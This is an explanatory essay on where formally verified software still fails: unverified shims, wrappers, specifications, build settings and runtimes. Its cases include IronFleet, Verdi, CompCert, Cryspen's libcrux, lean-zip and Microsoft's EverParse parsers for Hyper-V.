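IronFleet had none of the eleven bugs, and it also had the fewest unverified components. According to the opening of IronFleet's paper, which Fonseca and colleagues reproduce in the slides for their study, the proofs extend to the bytes of each UDP packet and allow for packets that are lost, reordered or duplicated. IronFleet's developers also proved that every message fits in a packet, but they did this by limiting the size of the data the replicas hold. IronFleet's result is good evidence for extending verification to more of the system. However, Verdi was the only one of the three that saved its data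 to disk and recovered it after a crash, so IronFleet could not have had Verdi's three disk bugs.

### A feature that the specification did not require

IronFleet's four bugs were in its specification and its tools. The specification did not require servers to filter out repeated requests. A client resends its request if it gets no answer, so a server may receive the same request twice. If the request is to add one to a counter, the server should carry it out only once. IronFleet's code did filter out repeated requests, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the implementation to disable the filter, the program still passed verification.

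They also confirmed the gap by combining the specification of IronFleet's small counter application with that of the main library and proving that a single operation could leave the counter at any value. IronFleet's developers agreed that the specification didn't cover repeated requests and said they had known this. They didn't consider it a bug, because they understood linearizability differently and thought the application could do the filtering. They added a comment to the source code to say so. Under either definition, no proof covered the library's own filtering, so a programmer who relied on it because the library was "verified" would have been mistaken.

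The other specification bug was in a Chapar test program for the photo example. The program was supposed to check that the photo exists whenever the announcement does. It checked the announcement a second time instead, so the check could never fail.

Two of the tool bugs could make unverified programs appear verified. IronFleet's distribution paired a 64-bit prover with 32-bit versions of the libraries it needed, so the prover crashed. The verifier printed one message that counted errors in the program and another that reported the crash. A build script called NuBuild found no errors in the first message and never checked the second. It therefore accepted any program, including one that asserted something false, and built an executable from it. Fonseca and colleagues fixed this by changing the order in which the script looked for the messages. With the other bug, interrupting the verifier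 on Linux or macOS produced a report that the files had verified. These bugs don't undermine the seL4 developers' confidence in proof checkers, because neither was in the part of the tool that reasons about proofs, but a project also needs the code around the checker to be correct.

### Testing only the boundary

If the proof covers the core, testers can skip the core and focus on the proof's assumptions. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit called PK on this principle. For Verdi, they removed the verified code and connected three small test programs directly to the shim. One tests whether messages between servers arrive intact, another does the same for messages between clients and servers, and the third tests whether the log survives a crash and recovery. During these tests, a fuzzer intercepts calls to the operating system and does whatever the system's rules permit, such as duplicating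 and reordering packets, cutting disk writes short, and returning errors for no apparent reason. The toolkit also detects hangs by reporting servers that take too long to respond.

To test specifications, PK automates the seven-line experiment. It disables random pieces of the implementation, for example by removing a statement or changing a condition, and checks whether the result still verifies. If it does, the specification probably doesn't require what the disabled piece did. In three IronFleet functions that a tester chose, PK tried to disable the filter for repeated requests without failing verification. This took an average of 18 attempts in one function, 377 in another and 8,015 in the third. To test the tools, PK gives the verifier tasks that should fail and checks that they do.

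PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs, including every shim bug except the stack overflow. The other two it misses are the faulty check in the photo program and the misleading report after an interruption. Tests that take little effort would have caught most of these bugs. But Fonseca and colleagues designed the toolkit after finding them, so the score doesn't show what share of bugs such tests would catch in another system.

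Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three research prototypes, which is not enough evidence to estimate how common such bugs are. They also did not look for faults in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifier, so the concentration of bugs at the boundary partly reflects where they searched.

The absence of protocol bugs is harder to explain away. For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems (LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra). Of the 555 bugs, 12 were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because these systems are much larger and have many more users to find bugs. Still, experienced programmers made protocol errors in mature software, while a long, deliberate search found none in the verified prototypes. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified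 systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, adds that similar shim bugs appeared in FSCQ, a verified file system, and that unverified systems probably have them too. Verification removed many other bugs and did not cause the ones in the shims.

### The same pattern in a compiler

Six years earlier, a study of compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor, had reached much the same result by a different method. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs, each with exactly one correct result. They compiled every program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and checked whether the results differed. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. One of the compilers they tested was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof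 that the code it generates behaves as the source code does.

CompCert also had bugs. One affected a function that returns `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the function should return 1, but the compiled version returned 0. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which prepares source code for the verified stages and was largely unverified at the time. Two more came from the specification of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the requirement that a certain number fit in 16 bits. The verified stages could therefore produce an instruction that no PowerPC can execute. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected it.

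Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested, where the compiler rearranges code to make it faster. They found none there in CompCert after about six years of processor time. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proof to cover some of the code responsible. Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later ran two more batches of a million random programs through CompCert and found no mistranslations. He points out that the popular compilers GCC and Clang do nearly as well with their optimizers off, and that CompCert's advantage over them in that mode is faster code.

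CompCert's later history provides a longer record than the distributed systems can. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) reviewed the bugs reported since and found none in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, an unverified output adapter that expands the finished instructions and prints them as text. In a variant of CompCert, for example, it printed the instruction "nand" as "and", which gives the opposite answer. Nobody noticed at first because programs rarely use "nand". Monniaux and Boulmé regard these as common programming mistakes that systematic testing would catch, and think researchers in the field pay too much attention to more exotic risks.

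A bug in CompCert 2.4 complicates the claim that the verified parts were faultless. Researchers at Seoul National University wrote a program in two files. One file sets a variable *x* to 1, changes it to 0 through a pointer, and prints *x* + *x*. The other file makes the pointer point to *x*. The program should print 0 but printed 2, because the compiler's analysis of read-only memory was wrong for files compiled separately and then linked. As Monniaux and Boulmé explain, CompCert's original proof was for a program compiled as a single module, but most large C programs are not compiled that way. As with Verdi's stack overflow, the verified core failed in a situation its theorem did not cover. The developers fixed the bug and later extended the proof to programs in several files.

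### Shrinking the shim, and checking the callers

Verdi's developers had begun to replace part of their shim even before the 2017 study appeared. Much of a shim's work is serialization, which means turning structured data into a string of bits and back. Simmons, in *Cheerios*, presents a verified library for this, intended to replace the OCaml functions that Verdi used. Its main theorem is

deserialize(serialize(*a*) ++ *b*) = (*a*, *b*)

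for any value *a* and any bits *b*, where ++ joins two strings of bits. Reading back a serialized value therefore gives the original value, and leaves whatever follows it untouched. If both ends of a connection use such a library, a newline inside a key comes back as a newline inside a key. The theorem doesn't cover a request of which only half has arrived, so the surrounding code still has to wait for the rest. Simmons also notes that the library gives no guarantee about memory use and might overflow the stack.

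*Verdi Cheerios* adds this serialization to an existing Verdi system and transfers the system's proof to the resulting version. *Verdi Raft*, the page for the current version of the software, lists Cheerios as a dependency. It also lists tools for testing the code that remains unverified, so the project combines verified serialization with testing. Others have since built tools that generate verified parsers and serializers, such as *Vest*.

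Translating Coq code into a running program is another unverified step. *Œuf* (Mullen, Pernsteiner and colleagues, 2018) presents a compiler proved to preserve the meaning of programs written in a subset of Coq's language. *A Verified Foreign Function Interface between Coq and C* (Korkut, Stark and Appel) describes a way to write one part of a program in Coq and another in C, prove each part correct, and join the two proofs. An adapter written in C can then have its own proof.

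These methods suit small systems whose developers are willing to prove nearly everything, but most companies have a lot of existing code and want to verify a little of it. In the interview study *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), 8 of 29 practitioners described connecting verified code to unverified components as a major challenge, whether the unverified code calls the verified code or the other way round. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues surveyed more than 30 systems in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (2023, revised January 2026). They refuse to call any of them "bug-free", partly because the assumptions behind a proof may not hold.

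In *The Secrets Must Not Flow* (2025), Arquint, Kishor and colleagues offer a way to check the calling code without proving it correct by hand. They applied it to Amazon's Systems Manager Agent, a program of more than 100,000 lines. They verified the part that sets up encrypted sessions, about 1% of the code, in less than three person-months. They then used automatic analyses to check the whole program for anything that could undermine the proof.

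The analyses look for interference with data that verified code is using and for leaks of secret data. For example, a verified function that sends a message might require that nothing else can alter the message in the meantime. The tools check that callers meet this requirement by tracing every pointer that could lead to the message, and they report an error unless they can rule out interference. To find leaks, they track secret data through the program. If a programmer adds a debugging line to the unverified code that prints all of a connection's details, including its key, the tools report that a secret would leave the program.

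This works because Arquint and colleagues allow only input assumptions that the automatic tools can check. Their guarantee still holds only if the program has no data races, which occur when two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time and at least one changes it.

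## A verified cryptographic library and its unverified wrappers

The distributed systems in the 2017 bug study were research prototypes. Verified cryptography is more widely used in everyday software, and in 2026 there was a public dispute about what users can expect from code described as "verified". The dispute centres on libcrux, a cryptographic library that the company Cryspen wrote in Rust. The programme of the OpenSSL Conference (2025) lists Firefox, OpenSSH and Signal as users of libcrux's post-quantum code, which is meant to resist attack by quantum computers. Cryspen also maintains hpke-rs, an implementation of HPKE, a standard method for encrypting messages to the holder of a public key.

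The critic is Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software, some of whose pages call Cryspen "CE Labs". Both sides have commercial interests. Cryspen sells high-assurance software and related services. Symbolic Software is a cryptography consultancy that does security audits, and in May 2026 it released hpke-ng, a direct rival to hpke-rs. Most of the dispute concerns public code, though, so readers can check the technical claims without trusting either company.

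### What Cryspen proved

Some of the verified code in libcrux comes from HACL\*, an older library by researchers at Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University. They wrote its algorithms in F\* and proved that the code uses memory safely and computes what a mathematical specification requires. Cryspen translates this code into Rust with a research tool and adds functions by hand so that other programs can call it. In the documentation for *libcrux 0.0.4*, Cryspen warns that these top-level functions may not be verified.

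For two newer standards, ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA for signatures, Cryspen's programmers wrote the Rust code themselves. A tool called hax translates it into F\*, where the proofs are done. Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM*, demonstrate the method on a function that does much the same job as SymCrypt's `reduce` but also accepts negative numbers. They first prove that no calculation in it can overflow, so the function never "panics", Rust's term for stopping with an error. They then prove its contract, which is that for any input between −2²⁶ and 2²⁶, the output lies between −3328 and 3328 and equals the input modulo 3329. Both proofs rely on hand-written F\* models of Rust's basic operations, which are part of the trusted base.

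These proofs do not cover the hand-written functions that call the algorithms, the code that adapts the algorithms to particular processors, or the protocol code in hpke-rs.

### A crash, a wrong hash and a missing check

One component, libcrux-psq, helps two parties set up a shared key. It can use AES-GCM, a cipher that attaches a tag to each message so that the receiver can detect tampering. If the tag doesn't match, the verified decryption routine returns an error. The wrapper around it then called `.unwrap()`, a Rust operation that extracts a successful result and panics if there isn't one. Anyone able to deliver one malformed message could therefore crash the program. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) reproduces the code, including a commented-out line just below the faulty one that would have passed the error on. A stronger proof about decryption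 would not have prevented the crash, because decryption already worked correctly and the fault was in how the wrapper handled the error.

The wrong hashes came from code that the verified code relied on. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use the hash function SHA-3, and some ARM processors have a special instruction that speeds it up. For processors without the instruction, libcrux had an unverified substitute in ordinary code, which passed on the wrong arguments. In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, reported that the same starting value produced different keys and signatures on an Ampere processor and an Apple one. GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) reports that the error corrupted the SHA-3 results and led to wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures.

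Cryspen's automatic tests compare the library's results with published values, which would have exposed the fault on an affected machine. But the developers' machines had the instruction, so the tests never ran the substitute. Cryspen fixed the bug in the next version. Symbolic Software complains that the company did so without announcing it, and that an outside developer, Joe Birr-Pixton, had to file the public advisory.

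hpke-rs omitted a check that the HPKE standard requires. HPKE can use X25519, in which each party combines its own secret key with the other's public key to compute the same shared secret. A few unusual public keys make the result zero whatever the secret key is, so an attacker who gets a program to accept one of them knows the shared secret. The standard therefore requires programs to check for an all-zero result and stop if they find one.

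Zero is the mathematically correct result for those keys, so a proof that a program computes X25519 correctly would not ensure that the check is present. How much an attacker gains without the check depends on the protocol, since someone who can substitute a bad public key can often substitute their own and read the messages anyway. Still, the standard requires the check, and adding it took a single comparison.

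### Thirteen vulnerabilities of five types

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries, eleven of them new. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. At least one of the nine affected ordinary users. At Signal's request, Cryspen had added to libcrux a new way of running ML-KEM in stages (*Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*). Versions of the code for different processors ordered the bytes in a number differently, so some Signal messages failed to decrypt.

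Another of the nine involved nonces, numbers that must never repeat under the same encryption key. hpke-rs derived them from a 32-bit counter, which returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The code checked for this by comparing the counter with a value too large for 32 bits to hold, so it could never detect the reset. Repeated nonces can let an attacker recover messages or forge new ones, although few applications send billions of messages under one key.

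Kobeissi sorts the failures into five types, which Red Sky Alliance summarizes in *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*. The examples here all come from the dispute.

| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Processor-specific code behaves differently from the model in the proof | The substitute for the SHA-3 instruction |
| Code that calls a verified algorithm omits a check or mishandles an error | The missing zero check and the decryption crash |
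| The specification leaves out a rule that some users need | An ECDSA signature (*r*, *s*) has a second valid form, (*r*, *n* − *s*), which Bitcoin's rules exclude |
| Code that joins verified parts does so wrongly | A wrapper fixed five bits of an Ed25519 seed before hashing it, which cut the possible seeds from 2²⁵⁶ to 2²⁵¹ |
| The specification or proof is itself wrong | The ML-KEM decompression formula, explained below |

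These are not equally serious. Nobody can search 2²⁵¹ seeds, and the second form of an ECDSA signature matters only to systems that treat signatures as unique. The total of thirteen is therefore better evidence of how many different things can go wrong around a proof than of the danger to users.

Kobeissi also found the same five types in the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library, but Amazon managed them differently. According to Red Sky Alliance, Amazon claims to have verified only portions of its projects' code, reruns the proofs automatically on every change, and keeps machine-readable records of which parts have a proof on which platform.

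### A specification that turned zero into 832

To save space, ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3328 into *d* bits, where *d* depends on the kind of data. The receiver expands a compressed value *y* by multiplying it by 3329/2*ᵈ* and rounding to the nearest whole number. A program can round a division to the nearest whole number by adding half the divisor before dividing and then dropping the remainder. The divisor is 2*ᵈ*, so the formula is

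(3329*y* + 2*ᵈ*⁻¹) / 2*ᵈ*, rounded down.

Cryspen's F\* specification added 1664 instead of 2*ᵈ*⁻¹ in its decompression formula. The number was apparently copied from the compression formula just above, which divides by 3329 and correctly uses 1664, half the divisor rounded down. With *d* = 1, which ML-KEM uses for the bits of the message, the correct decompression formula turns 0 into 0 and 1 into 1665. These values are as far apart as possible because the numbers wrap around at 3329. The specification turned 0 into 832 and 1 into 2496. A program that followed it would have placed a zero almost exactly halfway between the two correct values, where a little noise could make it read as a one.

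No program did follow it. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) shows that the Rust code used the correct formula. (It also overstates the error slightly, by claiming that the two formulas disagree on every input. At *d* = 11 they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible values, including zero.)

The code was correct and the specification was wrong, so nobody can have completed a proof that they match. F\* did not detect the mismatch because the build files were set to "admit" the module that should have connected the code to this specification, which means accepting its claims without checking them. Cryspen's table of verification status nevertheless marked the module as fully verified.

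A false step in another proof went undetected in the same way. It was the claim that a function for extracting 12-bit numbers (0 to 4095) returns only numbers that fit in one bit. By default, the settings accepted slow modules, including this one, without checking their proofs, and Symbolic Software found nothing in the repository that turned on the full check. The status table also marked this module as verified, although a comment at the top of its file gave its status as "Lax", F\*'s term for checking without the proofs.

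In the remaining two errors of this type, the specification of ML-KEM encryption left out a conversion step, and the specification of multiplication in ML-DSA multiplied the first number by itself instead of by the second.

### Cryspen's reply

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, led the Inria team that helped create HACL\*. A week after Symbolic Software's first post, Bhargavan (2026) defended the method in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* but conceded a good deal about its limits. Most bugs in conventional cryptographic libraries are memory errors, calculation errors, or timing leaks. Proofs can rule out the first two throughout a large body of code, so reviewers can concentrate on the rest.

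HACL\* is Bhargavan's main evidence. Its 245,000 lines of F\* produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly, which rely on about 1,800 lines of unproved C stubs, small pieces of connecting code. In nine years of use, the developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the stubs, for example in the handling of byte order on machines the project did not test. The stubs therefore accounted for most of these errors, although they are little more than 1% of the size of the generated code. The distributed systems showed the same pattern. This evidence supports Bhargavan's case as much as Kobeissi's, since 1,800 lines are much easier to review than 135,000.

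Bhargavan wrote in the reply that all the code has to be reverified before anyone can merge a proposed change. The build settings contradict this, because admitted modules skip the check. The reply's claim that each part of the library "carefully documents" what Cryspen has proved is only partly true. Cryspen did publish the status of individual modules, labelled some parts as not yet verified, and warned that the compiled programs carry no guarantee against timing leaks. But a table that marks unchecked proofs as complete misleads even careful readers.

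The third claim was that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software replied the same day by citing the errors in the ML-KEM specification and proof. Whether these errors refute the claim depends on what counts as verified code. The running program was correct in both cases of specification error, and none of the four errors involved code that gave a wrong answer despite being covered by a completed proof. The claim therefore holds if "verified code" means only modules whose proofs someone had actually run, but Cryspen's documentation had led users to believe there were more of these modules than there were.

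Symbolic Software also objects that the reply omitted most of its findings, including everything in hpke-rs, and that Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes before adopting them. Bhargavan asked reviewers to report problems privately and to be patient while the company investigates. The criticism of the omissions is fair, but Cryspen did disclose some of the findings. Its advisory from that day, which GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026) reproduces, covers the decryption crash and the Ed25519 seeds and credits Kobeissi with reporting both.

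### Proofs about a translation

Running every proof on every change would still leave a gap, because F\* checks hax's translation of the code, while users run the original Rust. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) looks for differences between the two. Kobeissi wrote five small cryptographic programs that compile, pass ordinary tests and go through hax without a warning, but each has a security property that the proof doesn't cover.

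One of them signs messages with ML-DSA. The signer generates a candidate signature and tries again if any of its numbers is too large, because large numbers gradually reveal the secret key. The number of attempts isn't fixed in advance, so F\* needs a quantity that shrinks on every pass to show that the loop ends. If the programmer doesn't provide one, hax fills in the constant 0. Each pass would then have to satisfy 0 < 0, which is impossible, so F\* can't use the body of the loop to prove anything about the signature. F\* would give no warning if a programmer reversed the test so that the loop kept only the dangerous candidates.

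Another program uses `assume!`, a command that makes F\* accept a fact without proof and has no effect at runtime. The program sets a bit that should be clear and then assumes that it is clear. F\* can prove anything from that contradiction, as with the impossible hypotheses described earlier. A programmer has to write a false assumption for this to happen, but reviewers can at least search the code for `assume!`.

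hax also models arithmetic as it works in Rust's debug builds, where a number that grows too large stops the program. In the release builds that people normally use, the number silently wraps around, as the hpke-rs counter did. If a caller breaks a function's input assumption, the F\* model therefore predicts a crash where the real program may carry on with a wrong answer.

The example about ChaCha20, a cipher that repeatedly rotates the bits of a number by fixed amounts, is weaker. hax's library for F\* doesn't define rotation, so F\* cannot prove that rotating by 16 places differs from rotating by 15. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade*, a summary of the paper, concludes that a cipher with the wrong amounts would still "verify". This is true if the proof shows only that the program never panics. But if the specification calls for 16 places and the cipher rotates by 15, the proof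 would fail because F\* could not prove the two rotations equal.

All five programs are demonstrations, and Kobeissi did not find these faults in libcrux itself. Two of the five failed F\*'s full check for an unrelated reason, so they would pass only in a project that admits such modules. Symbolic Software confirmed by experiment that hax works as intended on simple arithmetic and on loops of fixed length, which make up much of a cryptographic algorithm. The zero in the loop translation needs a one-line fix. Closing other gaps would require hax to start from a later stage of Rust's compilation.

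### Publishing the scope of a proof

Before relying on a verified library, a user needs to know which lines have proofs, for which platforms, and whether the proofs run on every change. A single label can't show all of this. *libcrux 0.0.4* uses a green badge for parts in which "most (or all)" of the default code has a proof, but the badge doesn't show whether the code for a particular processor has one.

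Some projects state the scope of their proofs plainly. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, an AI system that proved two existing libraries correct without changing their executable code. Given the top-level contracts and a trusted library of basic facts, it took 11.4 hours and $466.99 in recorded model costs. The paper states that the proofs for one library cover its portable version but not its SIMD versions, which use instructions that process several numbers at once. A user whose machine selects a SIMD version can tell from this that the proofs don't apply to the code it runs.

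When a project discloses less, Kobeissi's paper offers a four-step audit that needs only a text editor and a command line. The auditor finds the code that the project excludes from translation or admits without checking, compares the specification with the published standard, confirms that the proofs reach the prover, and compares the documentation with the build settings. The second step would have caught the error involving 1664, and the last would have caught the one in the status table. Software can do part of this work. Slides by Max Tegmark describe VeriLib, a tool that lists every admitted step and axiom in a proof, with a reason for each.

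A project can also move the boundary between verified and unverified code. Wrappers can have proofs of their own. With Cryspen's help, Oliveira, Hülsing and colleagues verified key components of Sandwich, a layer that gives applications a common way to call different cryptographic libraries (*Real-World Verification of Software for Cryptographic Applications*, 2025). Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental library written by language models, implements each algorithm separately in assembly for six processor families and has a proof for each implementation, which removes the compiler from the trusted base. People still have to review the algorithm and processor specifications, and anyone who builds a protocol on the library still has to include the checks that the protocol requires.

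*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) extends verification to the protocol. Its AI agents proved security properties of Signal's own library, including the secrecy of its opening handshake, directly from the unmodified machine code. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor rules. Those lines could still contain a wrong constant, but it would be more likely to be caught than the one in libcrux was. If a specification contained the erroneous 1664 and the code did not, a proof that the two matched would fail. If both contained it, the proof would pass, but a test against published values would expose the error.

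## Parsers in front of a verified decompressor and inside Hyper-V

A parser is an adapter that turns raw bytes into structured data, and the bytes often come from a stranger. Programmers usually write parsers by hand, and their mistakes can remain for decades. *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* (Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a Linux file that reads internet packet headers. Programmers added a missing bounds check to it in 2019, some 20 years after the file entered the kernel.

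In lean-zip, a compression library, an unverified parser feeds a formally verified decompressor. The network switch in Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running virtual machines, has the reverse arrangement, with a verified parser in front of an unverified switch.

### A theorem about the program's own files

zlib is a widely used C library that compresses data in a format called DEFLATE. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the non-profit that develops the proof checker Lean, had Claude convert zlib to Lean with very little guidance. de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes the work. Claude wrote a version of the library in Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof checker, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then proved theorems about it. The main theorem is that for any data smaller than 1 GiB and any compression level,

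decompress(compress(*data*, *level*)) = *data*.

de Moura, Lean's chief architect, puts the size limit down to the way Claude happened to build the proof. A later version of the theorem, in slides from Lean, replaces it with a maximum output size that the caller chooses.

Written as a contract, the theorem assumes that the decompressor's input came from lean-zip's own compressor. Most compressed files come from other programs, and the theorem covers one of those only if lean-zip would have produced exactly the same bytes. Few valid files meet that condition. The compression level is an 8-bit number, so the theorem covers at most 256 compressed versions of any given data. But DEFLATE allows a compressor to store data unchanged in blocks split at any points, so 1,000 bytes have 2⁹⁹⁹ valid versions of that kind alone.

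The theorem doesn't require the format to be DEFLATE. Suppose "compress" put a zero byte in front of the data and "decompress" removed the first byte of whatever it received. The equation would hold, but the program couldn't open files compressed by other software. In de Moura's account, the evidence that lean-zip behaves like zlib is that it passed zlib's tests. That is good evidence, but unverified software has the same kind.

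Proving something about everyone's files first requires a formal description of DEFLATE. Senjak (2018) found the official standard hard to read and wrote a formal description in Coq for a doctoral thesis, but acknowledges that the description itself cannot be verified. Nayuki wrote a decompressor from the standard alone and found gaps in it, described in *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard*. Anyone who formalizes the standard has to decide what should happen in those cases.

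A weaker theorem can still cover every file. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a small Lean decoder for Zstandard, a newer compression format. The decoder builds a table from a list of probabilities in the file, then jumps from entry to entry as it reads more bits. Language models proved in about 20 minutes that, for any list of probabilities, including one an attacker chose, whenever the code produces a table, every jump lands inside it. This rules out one way for a bad file to do damage, but it doesn't establish that the decoder's output is right.

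### What 105 million runs found

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an April 2026 post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, reports an attempt to break lean-zip. The blogger deleted the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code had proofs and give up early, then asked it to look for bugs. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105,823,818 runs, and wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks against zlib.

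It found no memory errors in the Lean application code, but it did find a crash in lean-zip's archive parser and a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that gives compiled Lean programs access to memory and files.

The clean result for the application code is impressive compared with the C library's record. zlib's official page, *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*, lists a recent fix for a function that could write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer. But the round-trip theorem can't explain the clean result, because it doesn't apply to the malformed files that fuzzers produce. The main reason is probably the Lean language, in which ordinary code can read an array element only with a proof that the element exists or a check at run time.

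A ZIP archive records the compressed size of each file inside it. lean-zip's archive parser, which had no theorems proved about it, had the runtime read that many bytes. The runtime reserves memory before it reads, so a 156-byte archive that listed a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard `unzip` program avoids this by first comparing the size with the length of the archive.

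A proof about the read operation might not have helped. ImperialViolet's decoder has a read function whose type guarantees that it returns exactly *n* bytes if it returns at all. lean-zip's parser could have met the same guarantee and still crashed, because the guarantee sets no upper limit on *n*. In the Zstandard decoder, *n* comes from a three-byte header, which can't hold a number above about 17 million.

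The same unchecked number could also trigger the overflow in the runtime. To store *n* bytes, the runtime needs *n* + 24 bytes, because it keeps its own information beside the data. It calculated this sum in 64-bit arithmetic without checking whether the total would wrap around. For example, 8-bit arithmetic wraps around at 256, so a request for 250 bytes would need 274, which becomes 18. The runtime would reserve 18 bytes and then allow the read to put up to 250 bytes there, overwriting whatever came next in memory.

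A limit in the archive parser would have blocked both faults by this route. Lean (2026) fixed the runtime in version 4.29.1, released on 14 April, so that an oversized request now produces an out-of-memory error. The fix also protects other Lean programs, but it doesn't replace the missing limit because an out-of-memory error can still stop the program.

### Beneath and beside the theorem

Lean-zip's theorem is still true despite the overflow, because the theorem is about functions as Lean defines them and the fault was in the C++ code that runs them. A fault in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, could be worse, because the kernel might then accept a proof of something false. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* describes such a fault in versions before 4.32.2, where the kernel omitted a type check on certain expressions that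 extract a field from a structure. So the seL4 developers' confidence in proof checkers does not automatically apply to every checker. Programmers have written several independent kernels for Lean, some in other languages, and a proof that exploits a fault in one will probably fail in another.

de Moura expects verified components to remove most of the trouble at boundaries. If each component has a proof against a shared specification, the argument goes, engineers can verify the pieces separately and know that the whole is sound. This follows from the rule for composing contracts, provided that the contracts fit. In lean-zip they would not fit even if somebody verified the archive parser. A perfect parser could guarantee that it passes on exactly the bytes in the archive. It could not guarantee that lean-zip's compressor had made them, which is what the round-trip theorem assumes. The decompressor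 would need a different theorem, for example that for every string of bytes it returns the data that DEFLATE assigns to that string or reports an error.

### A language for describing messages

Microsoft's EverParse proves a theorem of that kind about parsers. Its best-known use is in Hyper-V, which runs several virtual machines (guests) on one physical computer (the host). Guests send network packets through a virtual switch in the host's Windows kernel. If an attacker controls a guest, a mistake in reading its packets could give them control of the whole host. In some cloud services the customer doesn't trust the host either, so the guest's network driver also has to check what it receives.

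With EverParse, an engineer describes each message in a language called 3D (for "Dependent Data Descriptions"), which looks much like the part of C that defines data structures. Swamy and colleagues give this example of two fields:

```
UINT32 fst;
UINT32 snd { fst <= snd };
```

It describes eight bytes that hold two numbers, the second at least as large as the first. A later field can depend on an earlier one in other ways. A code at the start of a message can determine the layout of the rest, and a length field can determine the size of an array.

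Arithmetic in these conditions can wrap around just as it did in Lean's runtime. One Hyper-V message gives the position of a table within the message, and the parser has to check that the table fits. The obvious condition is *position* + *length* ≤ *size*, but a large enough position would make the sum wrap around to a small number and pass. The condition in 3D's library is

*length* ≤ *size* and *position* ≤ *size* − *length*.

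The first part ensures that the subtraction in the second can't go below zero. EverParse rejects any description whose arithmetic it can't prove safe, so an engineer who left out the first part would get an error instead of a vulnerability.

EverParse turns the description into a validator, a C function that checks whether a block of memory holds a valid message. Project Everest's *3d*, the manual for the language, lists what the proofs establish. The validator accepts every message that fits the description and rejects everything else. It never accesses memory out of bounds, and its arithmetic never overflows. It reads each byte at most once, changes memory only where the description calls for it, and allocates no memory on the heap. An unchecked length therefore cannot make the validator request exabytes from the heap, as lean-zip's parser did.

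These guarantees hold for any bytes, but they depend on the unverified C code that calls the validator. That code passes an address and a length, and the proof assumes that the memory at that address really is that long. The trusted base also includes F\*, its automatic solver, the tool that translates F\* into C, and the program that reads 3D.

Engineers can add small pieces of code, called actions, to a description to copy fields out of a message as the validator reads it. EverParse proves that an action uses memory safely, but not that it copies the right field.

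### Reading each byte only once

Copying packets between guest and host takes time, so for some packets the two share a region of memory. The guest can then change a packet while the host is checking it.

Suppose the host has a 1,000-byte buffer and the guest sends a packet whose length field contains 100. The host reads the field, confirms that the data will fit, and reads the field again to decide how many bytes to copy. If the guest changes the field to 5,000 between the two reads, the host copies 5,000 bytes into the 1,000-byte buffer. The check was correct, but the host used a length it had never checked. Programmers call this a double fetch.

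An EverParse validator avoids the problem by checking the packet and copying out what the host needs in a single pass. The guest can still change bytes during the pass, so the host may read a mixture of old and new ones. Swamy and colleagues explain that this is harmless because the guest could have sent that mixture itself, and the validator checks the bytes it actually read. In the proof, reading a byte uses up the permission to read it, so a validator that read the same byte twice would fail verification.

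The protection covers only the generated code. A description can make the validator return a field's address instead of a copy, which is faster for large fields. According to the manual, the application is then responsible for avoiding double fetches in that field.

The same problem arises with files on a disk. kim-em's README for the *lean-zip* library lists a known limitation: the program creates a folder and then writes files into it, and between those steps another user of the computer could replace the folder with a link to a different place. Fixing this would take an operating-system feature that Lean's standard library doesn't offer.

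### A year of description and 82 seconds of proof

By 2022 Microsoft's engineers had described nearly 100 Hyper-V messages from four protocols in 5,026 lines of 3D. The descriptions defined 137 structures, 22 types with alternative layouts and 30 lists of permitted values. EverParse generated and proved 22,393 lines of C from them, plus about 1,000 lines of header files, in 82 seconds on a laptop. *EverParse*, a 2025 set of slides by Ramananandro, gives newer totals of about 6,000 lines of 3D and 30,000 lines of C. Every network packet passing through Hyper-V now goes through this code.

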